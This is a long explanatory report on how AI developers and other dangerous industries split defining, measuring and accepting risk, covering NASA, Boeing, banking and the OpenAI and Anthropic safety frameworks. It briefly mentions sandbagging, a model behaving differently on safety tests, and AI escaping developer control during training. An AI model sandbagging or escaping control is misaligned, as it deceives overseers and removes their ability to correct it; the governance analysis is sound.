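# Separating who defines, who measures and who accepts AI risk

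## What does it mean to define, measure and accept AI risk?

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Before such a company uses or releases a powerful model, someone has to define what would count as too dangerous, measure how dangerous the model is, and decide whether to go ahead. Three separate organisations could do these tasks, or one executive could do all of them.

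Defining AI risk means deciding which harms count, where the thresholds lie and what evidence would show that a model has crossed one. Measuring it means testing a model and its safeguards and estimating how likely and severe the harms are. Accepting it means that someone with authority decides to proceed with the risk that remains.

Risk management had terms for these three jobs long before AI companies needed them. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), a reprint of the international vocabulary ISO 31073, lists "risk criteria" (what an organisation judges a risk against), "risk analysis" (working out the nature and level of a risk) and "risk acceptance" (an "informed decision to take a particular risk"). By this definition, an executive who releases a model without having seen the test results has taken a risk but not accepted it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*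 (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places the choice of criteria in the planning stage, before any testing. This order prevents a company from choosing its criteria to suit the results.

Frontier developers write their definitions into safety frameworks, which are published policies for handling severe risks. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Most frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability, such as at helping to make a biological weapon, at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or halt. A safeguard is anything that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests or security that prevents theft of the model. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, including risks that nobody has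 identified.

The wording of a threshold can leave a developer a lot of discretion. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), puts a model at the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the company's threat scenarios. A model that made an attack much easier, without being the only way to carry it out, would fall below that level, where the company weighs risks against benefits when it decides how to release.

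A capability threshold also doesn't specify how much harm is acceptable. It uses a model's capability as a proxy for risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from a risk tolerance, such as "no more than a 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A company can then measure a risk indicator, such as a test score, and a control indicator, such as how often a safeguard works. Any two of these three determine the third, so for a given tolerance a more capable model needs better safeguards. At the time of the paper, no developer set its tolerance explicitly. Each set one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and most outsiders could not tell what it was.

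Acceptance covers internal use as well as public release. Companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and Ziosi and colleagues found that outsiders know far less about how developers decide to do this than about how they decide to release a system publicly.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a developer's framework sets a capability threshold of 50 on a test of breaking into computer networks. A model that reaches 50 needs stronger safeguards before release. The company's testers run the test once and the model scores 46, with an error margin of 5, so its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 41 to 51. Then a colleague gives the same model better prompting and tools, and it scores 53.

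| What the company compares with 50 | Figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First score alone | 46 | Passes |
| First score plus the error margin | 51 | Fails |
| Score with better prompting and tools | 53 | Fails |

The model is the same in every row. The definer decides whether to count the margin, because no test result can show whether it is worse to hold back a safe model or to release a dangerous one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to build in a safety margin, as Ziosi and colleagues report, but developers often leave it out.

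Even with the error margin included, the range was 41 to 51, so 53 would still have been unexpected. A standard error margin describes chance variation within one test set-up, and better tools change the set-up. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model's ability is really a claim about a testing configuration unless it explains how the testers drew that ability out. It cites work by the evaluation group METR in which, on certain tasks, the choice of set-up made much more difference than the choice of model version.

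Both problems affect real scores. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a score of about 154 on the research group's capability index, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. A threshold of 155 would have fallen inside that range. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the effect of set-up by giving agents, which are models that work through a task step by step, small and large computing budgets. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a budget ten times larger raised performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. A score that is still rising when the test stops is a lower bound on what the model can do.

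At the invented company, the score of 53 triggers the framework's requirement, so engineers add a filter that blocks most, but not all, requests for help with break-ins. An executive must now either accept the remaining risk or spend more to reduce it, a choice that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) assigns to the "risk owner" in any safety-critical project. The executive accepts the risk and releases the model. Nothing improper has happened so far, because the company did what the framework required after the model failed the test, and a person with authority knowingly accepted the remaining risk. Releasing the model at 53 without the filter would have been an override, which is a decision to proceed against the finding, advice or required review of the people assigned to assess the risk.

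### What goes wrong when one party holds two roles

If the same team defines and measures the risk, it can change the threshold after seeing the result. After a score of 53, it might decide that a model crosses the threshold only when the bottom of its range does. If the margin is still 5, the bottom is 48 and the model passes again. The team might also conclude that the better tools were unrealistic, or that the test was poor and should be replaced. Any of these could be a sound scientific judgement, but the people making it know which result each choice produces.

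A party that both measures risk and accepts it can avoid an unwelcome result without falsifying anything, by stopping its tests early. Suppose the first score is 46, below the threshold, and the launch is next week. The party can simply choose not to commission a second test. AISI's results illustrate how much this can hide. When AISI allowed one recent model 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task, it could handle security tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it could handle tasks that take about 4 hours. On a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. A company that tested only with small token budgets could therefore truthfully report that its model had failed.

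Someone who both defines and accepts risk can change the rule just when it would block a release. The executive whose model scored 53 can raise the threshold to 60, and the release then complies. This is worse than an override in one respect, because an override leaves a record of the rule, the finding and the decision to go against it, whereas a rewrite leaves only a rule and a model that satisfies it. Thresholds do need revising as tests go out of date and evidence accumulates, and an outsider will often struggle to tell an honest revision from a convenient one. The date of the change and the list of people who had to agree to it are among the best clues.

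### Four degrees of separation

"Independent" can mean several things, and companies use the word for all of them. Between any two of the roles, the separation can consist of:

1. Different people. The tester did not build the model or draw the line, but may share a manager with those who did.
2. Different reporting lines. The tester answers to a manager who is not responsible for shipping the model.
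3. Different organisations. The tester works for someone else.
4. Different sources of money and appointment. The developer neither pays the tester nor chooses, promotes or dismisses them.

The list draws heavily on software engineering for spacecraft. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) divided independence into technical (separate staff form their own view of the problem, ideally with their own tools), managerial (the checkers choose what to examine and how) and financial (someone outside the project controls the budget). NASA's software handbook still uses those three headings. The Council also described four arrangements that roughly match the four degrees. "Embedded" checkers work beside the developers under the same management, and the Council considered them barely independent because the check depends entirely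 on their own diligence and integrity. "Internal" checkers report elsewhere in the same company. In the "modified" form, a separate firm does the checking but takes its direction and money from the same body as the developers. In the "classical" form, the separate firm gets both from elsewhere.

The degrees do not always come in sequence. At the time of the Council's report, the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle programme, but the programme provided part of its funding for this work. An outside AI assessor can be in a similar position, with the third degree but not the fourth. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies of early audits in which the developer selected and paid the "external" assessor, set the scope and in some cases could veto publication of bad results. The reverse is also possible. Guidance from the International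 Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), reproduced in Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required...*, allows a company's own unit to count as an independent organisation if its management and resources are separate enough from the main development.

How much separation is enough depends on the stakes. For electronic safety systems, the IEC table in Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* moves from an independent person to an independent department to an independent organisation as the required level of safety rises. AI developers have no agreed equivalent.

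### The arguments for and against separation

The usual argument for separation is about incentives. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that outside scientists would suffer from a catastrophic loss of control over AI as insiders would, but stand to gain much less from going faster. Separation would matter even if everyone were honest and patient, because people who share an office and a culture tend to miss the same things. The National Research Council warned that internal checkers are prone to errors of omission for this reason, and that embedded checkers may unknowingly approve a faulty group decision.

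A third argument applies mostly to defining risk. IEC (2022) describes tolerable risk as risk that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". If so, a company's engineers have no special claim to decide what is tolerable. Campos and colleagues conclude that regulators should in principle set the tolerance through a democratic process, as they do in aviation.

However, the people closest to a model know most about it. Cotra, who wants more outside scrutiny, describes a "massive information asymmetry" that keeps outside scientists from taking much part in discussions of safety standards. Distance also causes delays. The US Air Force told the National Research Council that the further its software checkers sat from the daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the developers, and a warning that arrives after release is of little use. One response is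 to bring outsiders in, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to host evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. That should help evaluators learn more about the models, but working beside a development team every day also exposes them to some of the social pressure that separation was supposed to remove.

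Splitting the work can also leave nobody responsible for the result. In the invented example, suppose the definer wrote "50" and forgot about margins, the testers reported "46, plus or minus 5", and the executive read "below 50" and signed. Each did the job assigned, but nobody decided that a possible 51 was acceptable. The standard remedy is to name a risk owner, which the Bureau of Indian Standards text defines as a person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk. The roles can still be separate, as long as the owner cannot rewrite the criteria or choose the tests.

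The hardest objection to answer is that measurement is full of value judgements, so defining risk and measuring it can never be fully separated. A current dispute illustrates this. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Labs would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, such as taking no account of the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity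 as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game it, though less easily than a promise to write a viable safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use). The dispute is about which measure should set the limit, and forming a view on that requires a measurer's knowledge.

Cotra points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims on the subject are too imprecise to verify. Whoever measures this risk will have to make judgement calls throughout. Cotra proposes that evaluators publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that readers can check those judgements.

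Where a test exists, whoever defines the risk can settle more of the judgement in advance. AISI is trying to work out "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's reach has stopped growing as its computing budget increases. If a stopping rule like this had been written before the first test, the decision to stop at 46 would not have been up to the testers.

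## What have other dangerous industries learned from separating these roles?

The best-known attempt to separate measuring a risk from deciding what to do about it comes from the regulation of toxic chemicals. In the 1970s, US agencies began to restrict substances on evidence that they might cause cancer, and critics feared that policy preferences were distorting the science. Congress asked whether a separate body should do the scientific assessments. The National Research Council answered in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which most people in the field call the Red Book.

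### The Red Book and its successors

The Red Book defined risk assessment as using the available facts to work out how a hazard affects people's health, and risk management as deciding what to do about it, taking account of cost, engineering and politics. In these terms, measuring risk is assessment, and accepting it is part of management. An assessment could have four steps: establishing whether a substance causes harm, working out how the harm grows with the dose, estimating how much of the substance people encounter, and describing the overall risk and its uncertainty.

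The Red Book committee asked agencies to keep a "clear conceptual distinction" between risk assessment and decision-making, so that a reader could tell which parts of a decision rested on science and which on economics or politics. It decided against moving assessment to an outside organisation. Some later readers took the book as a case for keeping assessors away from decision-makers, but the committee's recommendation was much weaker than that.

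The committee compared agencies that organised assessment and regulation differently. At the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a research office assessed many chemicals for other offices that wrote the rules. At the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, one directorate both assessed risks and drew up the early options for dealing with them. Neither structure reliably produced better assessments, though the comparison was rough because the agencies differed in so many other ways. The committee did see problems where assessors and regulators worked in different organisations, including delays and too little of the discussion that regulators need to interpret an estimate properly.

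Its more fundamental objection was that scientists moved to a new institution would still have to make choices that the data often don't settle, such as how to estimate the effect of low doses on people when the only data come from animals given high doses. The new institution would then have to answer politically for those choices.

The committee preferred to fix such choices before any particular case came up, so it proposed "inference guidelines" that would tell assessors which method to use unless they had good evidence for departing from it. It also wanted standing panels of outside scientists to review assessments. Members would serve fixed terms, and the agency would not have to follow their advice but would have to show that it had considered it. The review had to come before the agency announced its plans, because by the time of the announcement the real decision "has, for all practical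 purposes, already been made". The panels also had to be able to review decisions not to regulate. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be deciding that a model has not crossed a threshold, a finding that nobody inside the company has much reason to question.

By the 1990s the distinction had become stricter in practice. *Understanding Risk*, a 1996 report from the same institution, the National Academies, blamed "too strict a separation" for an unworkably narrow idea of what a description of risk should contain. Scientists were carefully answering questions that were only a small part of the decision. The EPA had spent $6 million reassessing dioxin, drawing on an estimated $1 billion of research, without settling the scientific dispute. An answer would still have covered only one chemical and mainly one disease, while the people deciding whether to build an incinerator had many other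 worries.

In one of the committee's examples, the definitive risk analysis of a waste incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio, was to wait for test burns, which could happen only after construction. Residents feared that the owners would by then have invested so much that the government could not refuse a permit, whatever the tests found. A developer that looks for dangerous capabilities only after paying for a large training run creates the same problem. Campos and colleagues recommend doing most risk management work before the final training run, partly to avoid pressure from release deadlines.

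The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2008, final version 2009) said that shielding assessors from the decisions their work supports misinterprets the Red Book. Its committee proposed that decision-makers, assessors and affected people first meet to list the options. Assessors would then estimate the risk under each option, and managers would choose. The committee was responding partly to delays. The EPA had been working on its assessment of the solvent trichloroethylene since the 1980s, and the committee did not expect a final version before 2010. The committee still kept the conceptual distinction between assessing and managing risk, and it insisted that managers' preferences not influence how assessors do the assessment.

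### Splitting a promoter from a regulator

In nuclear power, the US went further than the Red Book and created separate institutions. A 1954 law had given the US Atomic Energy Commission three jobs: making weapons, promoting private nuclear power and protecting the public from it. A history published by its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes these functions as in many respects "inseparable and incompatible". The commissioners who wanted reactors built also wrote the safety rules that slowed construction. They put weapons and promotion first, and the agency gradually lost its credibility on safety.

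According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to separate its development from its regulation. A law dated October 11, 1974 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*) gave research and development to one new agency and regulation to another. Both agencies opened the following January.

Each agency now had its own leaders and mission, but both still answered to the same president and Congress. According to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, an executive order has directed the regulator to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, which is close to the job Congress took away in 1974. Acharya (2026), in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*, reported that the regulator's chair, Ho Nieh, defended its autonomy while arguing that rising demand for electricity requires faster licensing. A month later,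 Patteson (2026), in *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*, reported on a bill that would reduce outside scrutiny of new designs. Faster licensing may turn out to be safe, but the 1974 split did not stop politicians from pressing the regulator to promote the industry.

The separation at the EPA was more fragile. Its Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) assessed chemicals but had no power to regulate them, and experts told Undark (2025) that this protected its findings from outside pressure. However, Congress had never passed a law creating IRIS, which the chemical industry often pointed out, according to Inside Climate News' *Dismantling of EPA’s Scientific Research Arm Fulfills Key Chemical Industry Goal*. PBS's *EPA eliminates research and development office as it begins thousands of layoffs* (2025) reported the EPA's July 2025 announcement that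 it was abolishing the research office that housed IRIS. The agency also announced that it was moving its scientific work into the offices that deal with air, water and other regulated areas. Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* dates the start of the reorganisation to September 22.

Within a year of the announcement, the EPA had also closed its chemical risk assessment office. The National Association of Manufacturers, which had complained that agencies used IRIS to develop "overly burdensome regulations", supported the closure. The old assessments remain available, with a disclaimer that they cover only the first two of the four steps of risk assessment.

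Undoing the nuclear split would take an act of Congress, whereas the EPA's leaders could end IRIS's separation themselves. A safety team inside an AI company is in a similar position to IRIS, because the executives who set it up can usually dissolve it.

### Taking waivers away from the programme at NASA

On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against flying in the cold because the rubber seals might fail. NASA managers challenged the advice, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. The shuttle launched the next day, and all seven astronauts died. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the discussion. NASA responded by creating a safety office at its headquarters, but the shuttle programme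 kept paying for much of the safety work.

In 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its return to Earth because insulating foam had damaged its wing at launch. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers had asked for images of the wing, and managers had refused. The design requirements did not allow foam strikes of this kind, but foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights. After each safe return, the shuttle programme became more willing to treat the strikes as a maintenance issue. It could do this because it controlled both the launch schedule and the waivers to its own technical requirements.

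The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the requirements, and every waiver would need its approval. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. In the system NASA eventually adopted, the programme manager still accepts the risk, but the relevant technical authority must agree. If the risk endangers people, they or their representatives must also consent.

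The new arrangement was publicly tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because of the remaining danger from foam. The agency's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They recorded their objections but did not appeal, reasoning that the crew could take shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, but this is weak evidence that Griffin was right, since earlier shuttles had also returned safely before each disaster. Still, Griffin had heard the objections before he overruled them, and both the objections and his decision were on record. In 1986, the officials who made the final decision to launch Challenger did not know that the engineers had objected.

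### Leaving the checkers on Boeing's payroll

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so the law allows it to delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. Boeing selected and paid the engineers who checked the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. They were supposed to represent the regulator, but their careers depended on a company that was in a hurry to compete with Airbus.

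The Boeing 737 MAX included software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made this software more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not learn how much it had changed. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

A 2020 investigation by the House transportation committee showed how the delegation had failed. In a Boeing simulator, a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic. The safety analysis assumed a response within about four seconds. Some of the engineers representing the FAA knew of the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who replied reported potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.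 Congress later gave the FAA a say in choosing these representatives and barred managers from interfering with their work.

Delegation makes sense because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. It is also the closest of these cases to current practice in AI, where developers run most of the tests on their own models. But an outside authority is a poor check if everything it knows comes from people whose employer wants approval. The regulator's own employees did not always resist pressure either. The House committee found cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists.

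### Matching the signature to the risk

In the US military, the level of a risk determines who may accept it. Under MIL-STD-882E, the military's 2012 system safety standard, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. The two ratings together give a risk level, and Defense Department policy assigns each level to an official. For a hazard that could kill someone, the three lowest likelihood ratings are handled as follows.

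| Estimated likelihood | Risk level | Who must accept the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional | High | The military service's top acquisition executive |
| Remote | Serious | The executive in charge of a group of programmes |
| Improbable | Medium | The programme manager |

People who represent the equipment's users must also formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. The rule makes it harder for a manager with a deadline to accept such a risk alone, and shows who accepted the risk.

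However, whoever estimates the likelihood also determines who must sign. In the standard's example figures, the line between "occasional" and "remote" is a chance of 1 in 1,000 over the life of an item. A risk estimated at 1 in 900 goes to the top executive, while one estimated at 1 in 1,100 does not. The safeguard therefore depends on preventing the programme manager from influencing the estimate.

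This scale would be difficult to copy for frontier AI. Its highest severity category starts at a single death or $10 million in losses, so almost every harm in a frontier developer's safety framework would fall into it. The scale could then distinguish cases only by likelihood, which is what AI developers are least able to estimate.

### Three lines in banking

Banks commonly divide the work within one company using the three lines model. The first line is the people who take the risks, such as traders and lenders, and their managers. The second line is risk and compliance staff, who help set limits, monitor positions and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are working and reports to the board.

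Many banks had such functions before the financial crisis of 2008, but the functions often failed. Lehman Brothers had a risk department, risk limits and stress tests, but the people taking the risks could alter all of them. Executives repeatedly raised the firm's overall risk limit, from $2.3 billion for 2006 to $4 billion for 2008, as the firm took on more risk. The firm also left some of its largest property and private equity investments out of its stress tests. Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, described these decisions in a 2010 report but concluded that they fell within the executives' business judgement.

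In Britain, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the three lines of defence had created "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that they had blurred responsibility, and that risk and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money.

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored US bank holding companies on the strength of their risk management, using measures such as whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives. Banks with stronger risk functions before the crisis had fewer bad loans and performed better during it. More cautious banks may have chosen to pay their risk officers more, so the study doesn't prove that the officers made the difference. But the results fit the British diagnosis that the second line needs status as well as a formal role.

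### Bringing these ideas to AI developers

AI developers have borrowed relatively little from this experience, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, proposed applying the banking model to AI companies. Research and product teams would form the first line, risk and compliance specialists the second, and internal audit the third. One aim was to expose risks that every team assumed another team was handling.

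Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, develops the third line. An internal auditor would examine whether the company adequately tests its models for dangers, such as helping to build a weapon, rather than run those tests, and would report directly to the board. The audit team could also receive reports from whistleblowers. Schuett acknowledges that audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors being able to recognise bad practice. Recognising bad practice is hard in a field where the methods are still new. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), external and internal checks on frontier developers remain largely limited to narrow technical areas.

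Campos and colleagues assign more of the roles to specific positions. Each major risk would have an owner in senior management. A chief risk officer would run the risk management process and challenge the owners' decisions but could not own any risks, because executives who advise themselves tend to yield to deadline pressure. A board committee would oversee management, internal auditors would report to that committee, and outside auditors would supply technical expertise that the internal team lacked. Campos and colleagues also warn that managers at each level have reasons to report good news, so the people at the top may see only a fraction of the relevant information.

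Their chief risk officer has less power than NASA's technical authority, whose agreement the programme manager needs. The officer can object, but management decides. A rule set earlier is supposed to stop a dangerous project by pausing development if safeguards cannot reach the required level. At Lehman, executives raised a limit of this kind. The design would therefore be much stronger if someone other than the risk owners had to approve changes to the thresholds.

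### Where the analogy is weak

Aviation has a public safety standard that manufacturers cannot change. The FAA requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to once in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single plane. Boeing could misjudge whether the 737 MAX met that standard, but it had no power to relax the limit to one failure per million hours. No public authority has set a comparable figure for AI, so even if a developer separates its testers from its executives, the testers may still be using a threshold that the executives chose.

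Aircraft and nuclear engineers can also draw on decades of failures. They break a possible accident into steps, estimate the probability of each from past experience, and combine the results, often in a written safety case. Campos and colleagues sketch an AI version, in which a model that scores 60% on a hacking benchmark would need a certain level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. They made up those numbers for illustration, and they concede that such links are hard to establish with current methods. The worst harms that AI developers worry about have not happened, and new models arrive every few months. People also disagree about what to measure, as in the dispute over pretraining loss.

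Chemical regulators in 1983 were closer to this position. Scientists had firmly linked fewer than 30 substances to cancer in humans, and had tested only about 7,000 of more than 5 million known chemicals. The National Research Council committee concluded that the basic problem was a lack of knowledge, which no reorganisation would cure. Reorganisation also would not help people find a danger in an AI model that they don't know how to test for. The Challenger engineers and the Boeing test pilot, however, had found evidence of danger that failed to reach or persuade the people with the final say. Separate reporting lines and a required second signature are much better suited to that kind of failure. Thin evidence also leaves more to judgement, so the incentives of the person judging matter more.

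AI also differs from aviation in when the danger begins. An aircraft endangers passengers only once it flies, so a review before the first flight is early enough. Campos and colleagues point out that an AI system could cause harm during training, for instance by escaping its developer's control. They want testing to continue throughout training and after release, so someone must have the authority to stop the work at any point.

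## Who decides what counts as too dangerous, and who can change the rule?

Each frontier developer decides for itself what counts as too dangerous and has kept the power to change that definition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the fullest published account of how a developer turns a general worry into a rule. The framework is in its second version, and OpenAI decided in 2026 to rewrite it.

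### From a worry to a threshold

OpenAI first chooses which abilities to track. An ability qualifies if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

1. Plausible. Someone can trace a path from the ability to severe harm.
2. Measurable. Testers have, or could build, tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe. The harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
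4. Net new. People could not already cause it, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable. People would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly repair it.

Three areas passed: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (AI speeding up AI research). Several others became "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. One is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently on a safety test than it would in real use. Another is nuclear weapons, because OpenAI believes nobody can study them fully outside a classified setting. Requiring risks to be measurable is sensible, since a threshold without a test is hard to enforce. But it also means that a grave danger can go without a threshold because testers don't yet know how to look for it.

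For each area of AI ability it tracks, OpenAI writes a threat model, which describes how that ability could lead to severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders, reviews and approves the threat model, which is then the basis for two thresholds. An ability is "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

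| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps someone with basic technical training make a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people |
| Cyber | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
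| Self-improvement | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Outperforms human research scientists, or cuts the time for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it took in 2024, for several months |

A model at High needs adequate security while OpenAI develops it and, in the first two areas, safeguards against misuse before release. A model at Critical needs safeguards during development as well. OpenAI had not worked out those safeguards when it published the framework, so the rule is to halt further development of a Critical model until it has.

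The last step is to attach test scores to these descriptions. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores suggesting that a model may have crossed the line. The SAG then makes a "holistic judgment" on whether it has, based on all the evidence, including the scores and how good the tests were.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) approves the definition of the danger and decides whether a particular model meets it. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates, appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. It also decides on changes to the framework after the SAG makes a recommendation. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, but nobody outside management has to agree before the rule changes.

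### Two definitions of severe harm at one company

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its duties under California and European Union law. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's thresholds of "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" are at least 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for money. A cyberattack that killed 300 people and cost $20 billion would count under the new framework but fall below the Preparedness Framework's thresholds.

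OpenAI says the two do different jobs. It uses the Preparedness Framework to manage what it sees as the most serious risks, sometimes going beyond what the law requires, and says the high bar ensures those risks get enough attention. Other safety measures cover smaller harms. This division is reasonable, but it means "severe harm" has no fixed meaning even inside one company, so readers have to check which policy an OpenAI statement refers to.

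The lower harm figures barely changed the thresholds. The legal framework sorts models into three tiers. For biological and chemical weapons, the second tier repeats the Preparedness Framework's High threshold almost word for word, and the third repeats Critical. If OpenAI had calculated the thresholds from the amount of harm it was trying to prevent, a figure 40 times lower should have changed them. The same threshold might suit both figures, since a novice with a known pathogen could kill 60 people or 6,000. But neither framework contains a calculation linking the harm to the ability, so an outsider can't tell whether it does.

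The two frameworks also cover different dangers. The legal framework includes harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which OpenAI had dropped from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. But the legal framework has no developed tiers for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests beforehand.

### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind count

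Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on its policy page on December 2. The policy has four thresholds. The first covers AI that helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second covers AI that replaces the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access and independence to plausibly sabotage something important. The fourth covers AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research, including research on AI.

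Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, without putting a figure on it, and gives existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. It deals with statutory definitions in separate documents, so it also works with more than one definition.

Anthropic's current policy no longer lists the safeguards that each future level of ability would require. Instead, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument, for each threshold, that the danger is under control. Anthropic made this change because fixed lists had proved too rigid, but it acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

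Both companies have limited their own discretion in one respect by measuring risk against a fixed baseline. OpenAI compares a model's help with weapons against the tools of 2021, and Anthropic compares help with new weapons against the best AI of 2023. If a company instead compared each model with the one before it, it could find only a small increase every time, even as the total danger grew.

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, uses "critical capability levels" for similar dangers. It added a level for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion. For misuse, the levels depend on whether a model would add to the expected harm at a severe scale. This definition includes likelihood, but the wording of the levels gives no number for "severe" or "expected", so the company has to supply both.

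OpenAI and Anthropic also differ on who can change the text.

| Policy | Who proposes or reviews a change | Who decides | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The SAG reviews it and makes a recommendation | The CEO or a person the CEO designates | The board may reverse the decision |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | The SAG, or senior safety, security, legal and executive staff | The legal department runs the process, with no named final approver | A board committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish company see material changes |
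| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the board must consult |

The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is the executive in charge of carrying out Anthropic's policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a body of trustees who are meant to have no financial interest in the company and who can elect members of its board. Anthropic's arrangement is stricter on paper, because executives who want to change the policy need someone else's approval. But the RSO proposes amendments, interprets the policy where it is unclear and approves releases under it, while the LTBT has a right to be consulted but no veto.

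### Changes made as a rule was about to bind

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since first publishing it in September 2023. It logs each change and the reason for it, which makes its record much easier to examine than those of companies that explain less.

The first revision, in October 2024, followed a review of how well Anthropic had kept to its own rules. The policy had required a full round of tests every three months, and the latest round had finished three days late. Anthropic (2026) said that the extra days had produced better tests, and that it was extending the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The delay was trivial and Anthropic reported it itself, but doubling the interval was an unusually generous response.

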